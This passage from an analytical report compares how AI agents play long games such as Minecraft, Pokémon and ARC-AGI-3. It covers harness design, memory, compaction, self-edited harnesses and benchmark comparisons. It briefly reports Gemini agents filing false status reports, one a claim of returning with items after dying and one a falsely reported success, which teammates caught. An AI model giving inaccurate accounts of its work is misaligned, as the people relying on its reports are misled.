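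Astra put these items in a chest near its bed. In Minecraft, a bed also sets where the player reappears after dying. A creeper, an enemy that explodes, then destroyed the chest and the bed, and Astra discovered the loss only later. In its commentary on the run, Vals AI called this "the most expensive creeper explosion" and wrote that everything went downhill afterwards. Astra then spent several hours doing nothing but farming potatoes.

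The game destroyed the items, so this wasn't a failure of memory. But it shows a limit of notes that rarely shows up in Pokémon. An accurate note of a chest's location can become false an hour later, even if the model does nothing. In a world that changes by itself, a player has to go back and check on its valuables or keep them in more than one place.

Notes should still have been useful after the explosion. A person who loses everything in Minecraft still knows where the mines are and how to make each tool, and usually recovers faster than a beginner. Astra's long period of farming suggests that it didn't make good use of what it had learned, at least during those hours.

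The model may have started farming potatoes because a player with no equipment needs food, and kept farming because of repetition. Both explanations are simpler than that of Tom's Hardware, which describes the model as "sad and defeated". After hundreds of turns of farming, the recent history contains little else, so a summary of it is likely to give farming as the current task. A model in that position may need a separate note of its main goal to get out of the routine.

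### A team of Gemini agents finishes the game

*A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, October 2026) reports that four copies of Google's Gemini 4 Argon finished the game by killing the Ender Dragon, its final enemy, after 27 hours and 14 minutes. Each copy controlled its character by writing short programs and read the results as text, without seeing the screen or pressing keys. The run is therefore evidence about keeping a plan going for more than a day, but not about playing from screenshots.

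The four agents made about 24,000 calls to the model and processed 1.35 billion input tokens, or roughly 56,000 per call. Compaction shortened each agent's history when it grew too long. Each agent had private notes and notes shared with the team. It had instructions to save whatever had to survive compaction, such as unfinished work and next steps, but the instructions contained no strategy for the game.

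Some of the most useful notes were code. Nineteen minutes into the run, one agent warned the others about a fault in the crafting command and explained how to avoid it. A small function containing the fix later appeared in 655 of the team's 2,783 programs. A function applies a lesson every time it runs, without relying on the model to read and follow a written note.

Members of the team could also catch each other's false records, which a single player can't do. One second after burning to death, an agent reported that it was coming back with twelve blaze powder, an ingredient the team needed to find the dragon. A teammate noticed the contradiction within three minutes. Another agent's program falsely reported a success, and the agent corrected the report two minutes later. If a single player had recorded one of these reports in its notes, it might have stayed there, as the parcel errand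 did.

Sharing information saved the run at least once. An agent drowned and dropped all twelve items that open the way to the dragon. Minecraft removes dropped items after a few minutes, so two agents sent a third the exact position and the deadline, and it collected everything with two and a half minutes left. Astra had no other agents to help it in this way.

The comparison with Astra can't show which memory system is better, because nearly everything else was different too. The Gemini agents played on Easy difficulty, and the software gave them exact coordinates, so they could use a note about a chest to go straight back to it. They still died 605 times. They also weren't the first to finish. Faldor and colleagues cite a hobby project in which a single Claude Opus 5 agent killed the dragon on September 15, on Normal difficulty, with 37 ready-made tools for acting in the game.

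The Gemini team's slowest stretch came from not realizing that crystals were healing the dragon. The crystals sit on top of tall pillars, and players normally destroy them first. This is basic knowledge about the fight, and Faldor and colleagues acknowledge that Gemini 4 Argon knows a great deal about Minecraft from training. Yet although the team opened the portal to the dragon after about 13 hours, no agent pointed out that the crystals were undoing all the damage until about 21 hours into the run. In the meantime, the agents had been writing rules for surviving the fight, such as where not to stand and when to approach. Once they went after the crystals, they destroyed all ten in less than five hours, and the dragon died 39 minutes later.

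## The Pokémon livestreams and what each harness supplied

Pokémon livestreams are the best-known evidence on how language models handle a long game. In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet took about 35,000 actions to reach the area of the third of eight gyms in Pokémon Red. By the end of July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had each reported that one of their models had finished FireRed, a remake of the same game, from screenshots alone. The models improved a great deal in between, but the people running the streams also kept changing the harnesses, so a later run may have got further because of a better model, more help from the harness, or both.

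### The main runs

| Date | Game | Model | What the harness supplied besides screenshots and buttons | Result | Reported effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Red | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Location, walkable tiles, team data, automatic navigation, note files | Reached the third gym's area | About 35,000 actions |
| May 2025 | Blue | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Position and map data, grid, text map, two helper agents, critic | Finished | About 406 hours |
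| 2025 | Red | o3 | Location, team data, money, tile colours, minimap, goals and notes | Finished | 18,184 steps |
| 2025 | Red | GPT-5 | Probably much the same | Finished | 6,470 steps |
| August 2025 | Yellow Legacy, hard mode | Gemini | Map data, notes, tools for writing code and defining helpers | Finished | Over 160,000 turns |
| November 2025 | Crystal | Gemini 3 Pro | Much the same | Finished | Probably 173 hours |
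| By early 2026 | Crystal and Emerald | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash | Various | Finished | Not given |
| About March 2026 | Blue | Gemini | Code tools, but no minimap, ready-made helpers or tile data | Finished | Not given |
| May 2026 | Red | Claude Opus 4.7 | Highlighted walkable tiles, notes, zoom, saved screenshots | Finished | No comparable count |
| June 2026 | FireRed | Claude Fable 5 | No maps, navigation aids or game data | Finished | Not published |
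| By July 29, 2026 | FireRed | GPT-5.6 Sol | Vision-only | Finished | Not given |

Some of these entries are uncertain. The PokéAgent paper (Karten et al.) gives 406 hours for Gemini 2.5 Pro on Blue without specifying which of the model's two runs took that long. It also lists a 173-hour completion by Gemini 3 Pro without naming the game, which is probably Crystal, the only game the paper credits to that model. It lists GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash together as having completed Crystal and Emerald, so it is unclear which model finished which game.

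Most of the streams aren't official company projects. Joel Zhang, who built the Gemini harness, is a software engineer unaffiliated with Google, and the GPT stream also came from outside OpenAI. David Hershey, who built the Claude harness, works at Anthropic.

### The GPT harness

In mid-2025, the GPT Plays Pokémon harness sent the model a screenshot with its location, its team's condition, its money and the colours of the map tiles. The model could press buttons and build a minimap as it explored, and it kept a list of goals and a notepad.

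The location was probably the most valuable of these, because models are bad at counting squares in an image. With coordinates, a model can record a door's position and return there without having to recognise the room. Coordinates and a minimap together replace much of what a person does by remembering how places look. The money and team data matter less, since a player can see them by opening a menu, but they save turns.

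In *Livestream*, a 2025 discussion on OpenAI's forum, viewers of the o3 run guessed at further details without being able to see the code. They estimated from the display that an average turn used about 20,000 tokens of new input, 40,000 tokens of input stored from earlier requests, and 1,500 tokens of output. One viewer put the first 3,000 turns at $1,080, or 36 cents each, at the prices of the time. At that rate, all 18,184 steps would have cost about $6,500. Another viewer noticed what looked like a separate prompt for the model to identify its mistakes, which would make it a kind of critic.

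The viewers also complained that the harness had the model plan its route repeatedly and got only a short move from each reply. One viewer watched o3 walk six steps left and right for five minutes. Another proposed that the model write small scripts for walking and fighting, so that it wouldn't have to decide every move separately. The Gemini project went in that direction within a few months.

TechRadar's *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time* reports that GPT-5 later finished Red in 6,470 steps, 64% fewer than o3's 18,184. This comparison is fairer than most because both models played the same game on the same stream, although the developer may have changed the harness between runs.

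### The Claude harness

The Claude stream gave the model more than screenshots, although it has a reputation for providing less help than the other streams. Hershey's published starter code, *Claude Plays Pokemon*, includes a function that reads the state of the game from memory. The streamed version did more. According to Summify's machine-made summary of one of Hershey's talks, it gave Claude three tools: one for pressing buttons, one for storing information in a knowledge base, and a Navigator. It also added a short text of game data and reminders about objectives and common mistakes.

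The Navigator could walk the character to a chosen spot, so Claude didn't have to enter each step itself. But *Research Notes*, whose harness was built from Hershey's code, found that Claude 3.7 almost never used the navigation tool at first and used it only occasionally later. A list of a harness's features therefore doesn't show how much the model relied on them.

By the time of Opus 4.7's run, Hershey's harness had lost some features and gained others. Hershey had removed "Critic Claude", a second copy of the model that regularly reviewed the player's actions and tried to get it out of loops. Also gone were hints for understanding the picture, more general advice in the instructions, and limits on button presses and memory files that were meant to prevent mistakes. But Opus 4.7 could now zoom in, save screenshots and send longer sequences of presses. It's hard to say whether the harness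 gave more or less help overall.

Even in that run, the harness gave the model information that human players can't see. Rock Tunnel is a dark cave, and human players usually get a move called Flash to light it. Opus 4.7 didn't need Flash because the harness highlighted the cave's walkable tiles. When the model ran into difficulty, it followed the ordinary advice about Pokémon and went to get Flash anyway, which viewers considered a waste of time.

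### The Gemini harness

Zhang initially built the most extensive of the three harnesses and described it in *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), a page for viewers. On every turn, the program drew a grid over the screenshot and added the player's position, the team's condition and map details from the game's memory. Gemini 2.5 Pro also received a text minimap that filled in as it explored. It then chose a button or called one of two helper agents, which were other copies of Gemini with their own instructions.

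The first helper, the Pathfinder, planned routes through mazes. Gemini had to do the search in its own reasoning, without ordinary route-finding code, for example by listing every square it could reach in one step, then in two, until it arrived at the target. The map it searched came largely from game data. The second helper, the Boulder Puzzle Strategist, worked the same way on the boulder puzzles in Victory Road. Zhang added it because Gemini could solve those puzzles only occasionally without it. The Claude models had no such helper.

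The Gemini harness also had a critic, called Guidance Gemini. Every 25 turns, it reviewed the last 100 actions and wrote a "Walkthrough" of what to do next, which drew on Gemini's training and was often wrong. Zhang had considered supplying an outside walkthrough but decided against it for fairness. Karten and colleagues describe the mid-2025 streams as having no explicit mechanism for evaluating their own decisions, which doesn't fit this account of the Gemini harness.

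Zhang argues that the minimap wasn't cheating, because people build mental maps while they play and models of that time couldn't. Those reasons are true, and they are also why the minimap matters so much to the result. It records every explored room, which Opus 4.5 failed to do for weeks in the Silph Co. building. But Gemini's harness also lacked at least one feature that Claude's had, an automatic navigation tool. It doesn't seem to have had a notebook at first either, since the page from June 2025 still lists written notes as a possible addition.

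Zhang also intervened during the first run on Blue. He maintains that he improved Gemini's general reasoning and never gave it specific hints, except to tell it that it had to talk to a member of Team Rocket twice to get the Lift Key, because of a bug in the game. For the second run, he promised to change the harness only if a limitation of the system left Gemini completely stuck, and to restart the game if that happened. The second run is therefore the better evidence. The Decoder's *Google's reasoning LLM Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Pokémon Blue* described the first run's victory as the work of a "well-coordinated AI model", not a sign of artificial general intelligence.

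### When Gemini built its own tools

Starting with Yellow Legacy, a harder game than Blue, Zhang removed the specialists he had written. He instead gave Gemini general tools for running code, editing notes and defining its own helpers.

*Continual Harness* (Karten et al.) reports several inventions that Gemini made without being asked. Gemini discovered a loophole that let a tool press buttons automatically, and turned it into a general function for sending sequences of presses. In Crystal, where switches open and close doors in an underground passage, it wrote a truth table in its notepad showing which doors are open for each combination of switches. Opus 4.5 never managed anything like this for the switches in the Cinnabar mansion. The Crystal puzzle still took Gemini days, because it had skipped a conversation containing a hint it needed.

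The model can also get stuck because of tools it wrote itself. On August 29, 2025, Gemini was trying to fly to the Power Plant and kept overshooting its choice in a menu. It deleted an old tool, wrote a new one to operate the menu, and put a note in its memory that it must use the new tool and "trust its output". The harness runs such a tool only if the model's reply contains the word "tool" in the field for button presses. Gemini's replies left the word out, so the tool never ran properly, and the model spent 1,003 turns, about three and a half hours, on Route 4. The obstacle was unrelated to Pokémon, but a person watching only the screen would have concluded that Gemini couldn't find its way out.

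The Crystal runs also provide an unusually good comparison of two models, because Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro played with the same harness. Gemini 3 Pro reached comparable early milestones with about half the turns and 60% fewer tokens. The models differed most in a lighthouse with holes in its floors. Gemini 3 Pro at first treated the holes as dangerous, but after running out of safer options it stepped into one and cleared the tower. Gemini 2.5 Pro went in circles on false assumptions and had used 16,403 turns before it got the badge for that part of the game. The harness can't explain this difference, which came from how readily each model tested its assumptions, something an unfamiliar game also requires.

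Around March 2026, Gemini finished Blue again with a much weaker harness. Zhang had removed the minimap, the ready-made pathfinding and boulder agents, and the data on which tiles are walkable, though Gemini could still write Python to find routes. Followers of the Claude stream considered this harness comparable to Claude's by then, so Gemini's early lead in Pokémon didn't depend entirely on the extra help from Zhang's earlier harness.

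### FireRed from screenshots alone

Karten and colleagues reported in March 2026 that no frontier model in the 2025 PokéAgent competition made more than trivial progress without an elaborate harness. Three months later, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 had finished FireRed using only screenshots.

Anthropic's published evidence is a 52-second time-lapse video, *Claude Fable 5 beats Pokémon FireRed only using vision*. According to the caption, the model had no maps, navigation aids or extra game-state information, whereas earlier Claude models needed a complex helper harness. Hu complained in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* that Anthropic didn't define a "minimal" harness. Anthropic also didn't report the cost or the number of steps, tokens or attempts. Its statement would be true whether the model finished on its first attempt or its twentieth, but a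 model that finishes on its first is much more reliable.

OpenAI gave even less detail about GPT-5.6 Sol. In an article about ARC-AGI-3 on July 29, 2026, it mentioned that the model had beaten FireRed with a vision-only harness on the GPT Plays Pokémon stream. This time the run was public. In about a year, the stream had gone from a harness that supplied coordinates, money and tile colours to one that supplied none of them.

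Two companies reported the same feat within two months, so the best models of mid-2026 probably could do it. The result is much less likely to hold for all strong models. *Kimi K3 Plays Pokémon FireRed with Vision Alone* reports that in Hu's vision-only harness, Fable 5 won the first badge within 2,000 actions, while Kimi K3 was still in the forest before the first gym after 1,999. By then, Kimi K3 had got about as far as Fable 5 had in its first 700 actions. Hu stopped long before the end of the game, so this test supports Anthropic's claim only for the early part of the game.

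The most obvious objection to the earlier victories is that the software was reading the game for the model. That doesn't apply to the vision-only runs, but the models' training data included walkthroughs of FireRed, so these runs don't show that a model can learn an unfamiliar game.

### Why the turn counts can't be compared

*Livestream* made an early comparison of the runs by number of steps, in which o3 reached the first badge in 710 steps and Claude 3.7 in 5,000. *Research Notes* ran both models with nearly the same harness and found that they had much the same trouble seeing the game, which suggests that a good part of the sevenfold gap came from the harness.

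A "step" in this stream was almost certainly one decision by the model, which could move the character more than one square. TechRadar presented GPT-5's 6,470 steps as steps the main character had to make, but the early o3 figures make that unlikely. The first 710 o3 steps took about 12 hours, or about a minute each, which is reasonable for a slow model's reply but much too long for walking one square.

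The harness determines how far a model can move in one turn, so turn counts are a poor way to compare Opus 4.7 with its predecessors. Opus 4.7 could queue longer sequences of button presses in a single turn, and could press A several times in a row during conversations and in menus. Suppose one model plays for 30,000 turns with two presses in each, and another for 20,000 turns with four. The second uses a third fewer turns but presses 80,000 buttons, compared with 60,000 for the first. One follower of the stream suspected that roughly this had happened, and that Opus 4.7 had needed more presses than Opus 4.6 to make the same progress, but nobody has published the count.

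Multiplying turns by presses per turn doesn't correct for the relaxed limit on button presses, because longer sequences also affect how well the model plays. Running away from a wild Pokémon took fewer turns in Opus 4.7's run, so random battles in Victory Road filled less of its history and it needed compaction less often. But an older model with the same freedom might just have made longer mistakes. Hershey presumably relaxed the limit because Opus 4.7 could handle it.

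Karten and colleagues count individual button presses in *Continual Harness*. This is fairer than counting turns, because a model can't lower its count by putting more presses into each turn. But the count treats a press that a pathfinder chose using game data the same as one the model chose from a screenshot.

Hours aren't a better measure, because the Claude, GPT and Gemini streams all froze the game while the model was thinking, so their running times depend heavily on how quickly each company's servers replied. During the loop on the way to the Power Plant, Gemini took about 13 seconds per turn, while o3 had been taking about a minute. At those speeds, Gemini could take three times as many turns as o3 and still finish sooner.

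The runs are also hard to compare stage by stage because the models don't do things in the same order. Opus 4.7 often left a dungeon when it got stuck, did something else and came back later. If it enters a cave on turn 5,000, leaves, and clears it on turn 9,000, it has spent many of those 4,000 turns elsewhere, which a chart of smoothly rising progress doesn't show. For these reasons, I would trust only comparisons in which the game, the harness and the limit on button presses were all the same, such as the one between the two Gemini models in Crystal.

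### Jev and the guide

In September 2026, a system called Jev finished Pokémon Red in less than a week. According to *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* (Downing, 2026), Jev is a decision model, which receives a list of choices and picks one, rather than a language model. The headline contrasted Jev with the chatbots that had "stalled for months" in the same game.

The comparison tells us very little about the models, because the program around Jev did nearly everything that made the game hard for them. Jev only chooses from a list, so it doesn't have to find a door in a picture or work out which buttons lead there. The surrounding software has to read the state of the game, find the routes, turn the situation into a few sensible options and carry out the one Jev picks. The software also held a guide. Mathiesen is open about this in *Jev Plays Pokémon Red*, where the game's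 Professor Oak explains that Jev "only knew where to go next because it had a guide". The line leads into an advertisement for Mathiesen's company, Frigade, which sells an assistant that guides people through software. When Jev still got into dead ends, Claude Opus 5 coached it out of them.

Jev may still have made good choices. Testing this would require running the same program with choices made at random from the same lists. If the guide removes most of the bad options, a random player might also reach the end, but take longer. Without that comparison, the run mainly shows that Pokémon Red is manageable once software reduces it to a series of short menus.

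Jev is an extreme case, but some harnesses for language models came close to it. Karten and colleagues list one by the company Nunu AI that gave the model information on the full map, the team, the items and the other characters, provided tools for navigation and planning, and took in stream viewers' comments.

### Should the harness be thin?

People who prefer thin harnesses want to know what the model itself can do. If the software reads the map, the software may be responsible for a win. The ARC Prize Foundation has a similar reason for using a plain harness for ARC-AGI-3. According to OpenAI's summary, a simple set-up makes a model's weaknesses easier to see and comparisons between models fairer. One follower of the Claude stream pointed out that we also test people with very little help, as in driving tests and law school entrance exams, even though working lawyers have colleagues and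 reference books.

The opposing argument starts from the fact that companies deploy these models with memory, code and other tools designed around each model's habits. Another follower of the stream therefore saw no reason to care what a language model can do without tools if it will never be used without them. On this view, withholding a good harness is more like switching off part of a lawyer's brain than taking away the lawyer's reference books.

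GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games tripled when OpenAI added compaction and kept the private reasoning that the plain harness discarded. A thin harness therefore isn't necessarily neutral, because it may remove something the model has been trained to rely on. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but its argument doesn't depend on that, since the added settings contained no information about the games.

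Thin harnesses can also hide abilities. Judging Opus 4.6's planning by its months in Victory Road would have missed most of what it could do. A thick harness that labelled the floor switches would have been a better test of its planning, though it would not have tested its vision.

When judging whether a model can learn an unfamiliar game, I think the amount of help matters less than whether that help would be useful in a different game. Someone in the same discussion proposed this test for written advice, and it works for software as well. A notebook, compaction and a place to run code would help in almost any game, so a model that needs them can still be said to learn the game itself. The Boulder Puzzle Strategist exists because its author knew the game had boulder puzzles, and nobody could have written such a tool in advance for a game that was new to everyone.

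## Experiments that change the harness and keep the model

The Pokémon streams can't show how much of a result came from the harness, because the model and the harness usually changed together. To find out, an experimenter has to run the same model on the same games in two harnesses. If $S(M,H)$ is the score of model $M$ in harness $H$, the gap between an old system and a new one has two parts:

$$S(M_2,H_2)-S(M_1,H_1)=\underbrace{S(M_2,H_1)-S(M_1,H_1)}_{\text{change of model}}+\underbrace{S(M_2,H_2)-S(M_2,H_1)}_{\text{change of harness}}$$

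Two livestreams that differ in both model and harness show only the combined effect of the two changes. Separating the effects requires a third run, with the new model in the old harness. ARC-AGI-3 has such a run. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the Standard harness, while GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the same harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter. Changing the model therefore added 54.9 points, and changing the harness added another 37.2, for a total of 92.1.

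A harness can help one model more than another, so the split would have been different if Sol had made the third run. In Pokémon Emerald, the same harness helped a strong model and hurt a weak one.

### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

ARC Prize ran Astra on its semi-private games at six reasoning-effort settings. The main difference between the two harnesses is that the Provider Adapter keeps the model's private reasoning and compacts long histories, while the Standard harness keeps only visible replies and notes. Neither harness adds hints about the games.

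| Reasoning setting | Standard: score | Adapter: score | Standard: cost | Adapter: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

Raising the reasoning setting from low to max added 45 points in the Standard harness but less than one in the Adapter. As TNW points out, Astra scored 34 points higher in the Adapter with no reasoning than in the Standard harness with maximum reasoning.

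The lower score therefore mainly measured how well Astra could rebuild its understanding from visible notes after every action. It is weak evidence about whether Astra could discover the rules, because Astra discovered nearly all of them with the same weights once the harness stopped discarding its earlier work. The people who set the human baseline also remembered their thoughts between key presses, so the Adapter is closer to the conditions of the human test in this respect.

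Forgetting also made runs more expensive. Astra's best run in the Adapter cost $18,817, while its best run in the Standard harness cost $26,098 and scored far lower. ARC Prize also compared 167 combinations of game and reasoning setting that Astra solved in both harnesses. The Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.66 times as fast.

The table can't show which part of the Adapter mattered most, because the two harnesses differ in several ways. The Standard harness drops the oldest turns when the history gets too long. *When the harness decides success* (2026) also reports that only the Standard harness instructs the model to take notes.

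With reasoning set to none (the bottom row of the table), Astra's score still rose from 35.2% to 96.7% with the Adapter. If Astra produced no private reasoning at that setting, the Adapter had none to keep, which suggests that losing old turns caused much of the low score in the Standard harness. Oddly, Astra did worse in that harness with a little reasoning than with none. At the low setting, it may have moved its thinking from its visible replies, which the harness kept, to private reasoning, which the harness discarded. ARC Prize doesn't explain either result.

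ARC Prize now reports both scores because it thinks they measure different things. The Standard harness compares all models under the same minimal conditions, and the foundation believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games that way. The Adapter shows what a model can do with the memory features its developer built for it. The Standard score is still relevant to long games because, after 50,000 turns of Pokémon, a model has lost nearly all of its original reasoning and depends on what it wrote down.

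### OpenAI's two settings

Five weeks before the Astra results, OpenAI published a similar test of GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's low score had puzzled OpenAI's staff, so they looked through some of its attempts. Sol spent a long time on each action and made little progress, and they traced much of this to two features of the official harness.

One was the loss of private reasoning after every action, which left Sol with its past moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind them. The other was that the harness deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, enough for at most about 42 frames of 4,096 cells each. By the hundredth action in a game, Sol could no longer see its first experiments.

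OpenAI changed both settings in its own harness, which kept the reasoning and compacted the history instead of cutting it off. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. Sol also completed all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had passed the first. OpenAI reports scores only for both changes together, so the contribution of each is unknown.

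The two settings didn't make Sol as good as Astra. Astra never scored below 96.7% with them, even though it played the semi-private games, which are harder than the public ones. So the harness can't explain most of Astra's lead over Sol.

OpenAI concludes that benchmarks should use the settings that developers use in their products. But each company would then use its own harness, and a high score might partly reflect good tuning. According to the technology blog Noqta, François Chollet of ARC Prize objects to harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" but accepts general settings that any customer can switch on, as long as the results state the settings and the cost.

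To support this distinction, Noqta cites a tuned harness with which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game but 0% on another. Noqta infers that gains from such tuning don't generalize at all, but two games are weak evidence for so broad a claim.

Chollet's rule keeps knowledge of the games out of the harness, but it doesn't define a neutral harness. For example, if a harness discards private reasoning, a model that reasons privately loses more of its reasoning than one that reasons in its visible replies.

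### Switching perception and memory on and off

*LMGAME-BENCH* (2025) tested parts of a harness separately. Its 13 models, from 2024 and early 2025, are all far behind current ones, so the paper is more useful for its method than as a guide to what models need now.

The harness has three modules. For puzzle games, the perception module reads the board from the game's own data and lists it in text, such as "Box at (2,3)". The memory module supplies recent states and moves, along with lessons from earlier mistakes. The reasoning module lets the model work through a long chain of thought before it moves. The table shows scores with the perception and memory modules switched on and off, each averaged over three runs.

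| Game and model | Neither | Memory only | Perception only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 4.3 |
| Sokoban, o4-mini | 1.3 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Sokoban, GPT-4o | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 2048, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120.5 | 118.0 | 117.4 | 117.3 |
| 2048, o4-mini | 97.6 | 115.1 | 117.0 | 120.6 |
| 2048, GPT-4o | 70.4 | 107.0 | 73.3 | 106.7 |

In Sokoban, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini did much better when they received the board as text, so reading the picture had been a major obstacle. GPT-4o scored zero even with an exact description, so its planning was too weak for better input to help. Providing the board as text would probably add little for the strongest models of late 2026, because GPT-6.1 did almost as well from pictures as from text in the Sokoban tests by Zhang, Tan and colleagues.

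With the memory module, GPT-4o's score in 2048, a game about sliding and merging numbered tiles, rose a great deal, but only from well below the random-play score of 100.4 to roughly that level. The module's lessons came from o3, a much stronger model, so some of the gain may reflect information about the game that o3 supplied.

Without the harness, 60% of runs across the six games beat random play, excluding models that can't read images. With the harness, 86.7% did. Some gains were large. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's Candy Crush score, for example, rose from 126.3, close to the random score of 116.5, to 484.0. The gains were significant in every game except Super Mario Bros., where scores varied too widely between runs.

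### Pokémon Emerald with and without a harness

In the PokéAgent Challenge, Karten and colleagues report that frontier models finished the route to the first gym in Pokémon Emerald with a harness, but completed effectively 0% of it without one. Without a harness, the models wandered, repeated actions that had failed, or got stuck in conversations.

The organizers' own harness has a central agent that keeps a plan of the whole route. It can call on a pathfinder and helpers for battles, gym puzzles and checking whether an objective is complete. Of the five frontier models the organizers ran in this harness, Gemini 3 Flash was the fastest, finishing in about 2 hours 24 minutes on average. Gemini 3 Pro needed fewer actions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 cost three to four times as much as the Gemini models.

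General tools for memory and code weren't enough on their own. The organizers also tried coding harnesses such as Claude Code and Codex CLI, which let a model write to files and run programs. The models that succeeded in the Pokémon harness lost track of the game in these coding harnesses and were often wrong about which objectives they had completed.

The Pokémon harness gave these models something they couldn't build themselves at the time, but much of it was knowledge of Pokémon, which wouldn't help in an unknown game. The paper calls a harness "a prerequisite for any progress", but Claude Fable 5's vision-only FireRed run later showed that stronger models need much less help than the ones the paper tested.

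The entrants' systems also relied on preparation. Of the 22 teams with valid entries, six finished the route. The winners, Heatz, had a language model divide the route into smaller goals and write a script for each one. They then trained neural networks to imitate the scripts and improved them with reinforcement learning. The trained networks played the game and finished in 40 minutes 13 seconds, so this wasn't learning with fixed weights. The fastest entry that relied only on a language model and a harness took 1 hour 29 minutes, slightly longer than an average person takes.

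To make such entries comparable, Karten and colleagues describe each system by its tools, its memory, how it represents the game, the feedback it gets on its own play, and any fine-tuning. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so systems that use it fall outside the question of this report.

### When the model rewrites its own harness

If much of a harness's value lies in knowledge of the game, the model might be able to gather that knowledge during play. *Continual Harness*, the paper in which Karten and colleagues also describe the Gemini livestreams, tests this on Pokémon Red and Emerald. Play begins with screenshots, a text map of the visible area, buttons and general instructions, and then goes through a cycle:

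1. The model plays for a fixed number of steps.
2. A separate call to the same model, known as the Refiner, reads the recent history and looks for signs of trouble, such as walking in circles, failed tool calls or a goal that has stalled.
3. The Refiner edits the instructions, the helper agents, the memory and a library of small programs called skills.
4. Play continues from the same point in the game with the edited harness.

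Each Emerald run lasted 24 hours and was scored on 31 milestones up to the third gym. The largest model tested, a Pro version of Gemini 3, reached 98% of the milestones for $215 in the minimal harness. When it could rewrite the harness, it reached all of them for $130. These results are medians of several runs. The main gain was in cost, because the model had already reached nearly all the milestones in the minimal harness.

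The smaller models gained less or did worse. Flash reached 77% for $30 in the minimal harness. It reached 80% for $42 when it started with a self-edited harness from an earlier run and kept editing it. Flash-Lite, the smallest, fell from 20% to at most 13%, at a similar or higher cost. A model has to recognise why it failed before it can write a useful correction, and a wrong correction stays in the harness and affects later turns.

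The skills improved during play. At first, the routes that Gemini's navigation programs found were nearly 50% worse than the best possible ones, but the gap soon fell below 10% and stayed there. The Refiner detected failing programs and repaired them during the game. But the model never used most of the skills it wrote, and in runs that started from scratch it rarely looked up its memory entries. Navigation programs accounted for most of the benefit.

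The paper gives conflicting accounts of what happened on Red when the model inherited an earlier harness and kept editing it. The main text has this approach beating a start from nothing at every milestone, but in an appendix it fell behind even the minimal harness after the model replaced its inherited helpers with new ones that it hadn't repaired through use. *Harness Continual Learning* would guard against such a decline by rejecting any update that breaks something that used to work.

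A Princeton thesis from April 2026, *Agent Scaffolding and Self-Adaptive Methods for Embodied, Long-Horizon Speedrunning in Pokémon Emerald*, tests a similar method called AutoEvolve. It compares five harness configurations, each running Gemini 3.1 Pro for 24 hours. The harnesses that the model built were at least as efficient as an expert's for about the first 80% of the benchmark. Starting with a harness from an earlier run sped up the early game by as much as 20%, but play got worse as the game became harder if the model couldn't keep editing that harness. AutoEvolve and Continual Harness use the same benchmark and much the same method, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent results would be.

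Because Gemini knows Pokémon from training, it may have recalled some of what it wrote into its harness instead of learning it. In a later blog post, Karten and colleagues tested Continual Harness on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, where the model has to discover the rules. They compared it with Hermes, another harness that can save skills, using Gemini 3.1 Pro in both. The model scored 20.54% for $774 in Continual Harness and 8.25% for $5,674 in Hermes.

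The model completed more levels in Hermes (70) than in Continual Harness (64). But on those levels it took 15.3 times as many actions as people in Hermes, compared with 1.48 times in Continual Harness, and ARC-AGI-3 gives almost no credit for a level that takes so many actions. In Continual Harness, 62% of the actions came from saved skills. In Hermes, the model wrote programs to find routes and read the board, used them once and then wrote them again. Only 0.07% of its tool calls there saved a skill or a memory.

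This is good evidence that a model can benefit from storing what it works out about an unknown game. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, though, because each harness played every game only once and they had different stopping rules. Hermes could use up to 10,000 actions, while Continual Harness stopped if a level took more than five times as many actions as a human needed, which kept its average low.

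### A complete record and a place to run code

A harness can leave tool-building entirely to the model. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave models files and standard coding tools, and tested the effect of adding a complete record of the game. One version of the harness logged every action and the resulting board, while the other gave the model only the recent history and whatever it had saved for itself. The logs could exceed 320,000 lines, but the model could search them with code and load only the parts it needed.

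The log raised the average score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games by 18 points across GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5, and by at least 15.7 points for each model. To find out why, Fox and colleagues varied what GPT-5.5 could do with the log.

| What GPT-5.5 had | Score |
|---|---|
| All coding tools, no log | 24.0% |
| The log, which it could only read | 23.1% |
| The log and text search | 27.2% |
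| The log, text search and Python | 38.3% |
| The log and all coding tools | 41.2% |

GPT-5.5 scored no higher with a log it could only read than with coding tools and no log. With both, it scored about 17 points higher than with either alone. A log of 10,000 board positions is of little use if the model has to read through it, but a short program can find every action that changed the score.

The model's own notes mattered much less when it had the log. When Fox and colleagues deleted all its files after every call, the score fell from 24.0% to 19.9% without the log, but only from 41.2% to 40.7% with it. A complete log avoids errors like Kimi K3's forgotten parcel delivery in Pokémon, because the model doesn't have to decide in advance what will matter.

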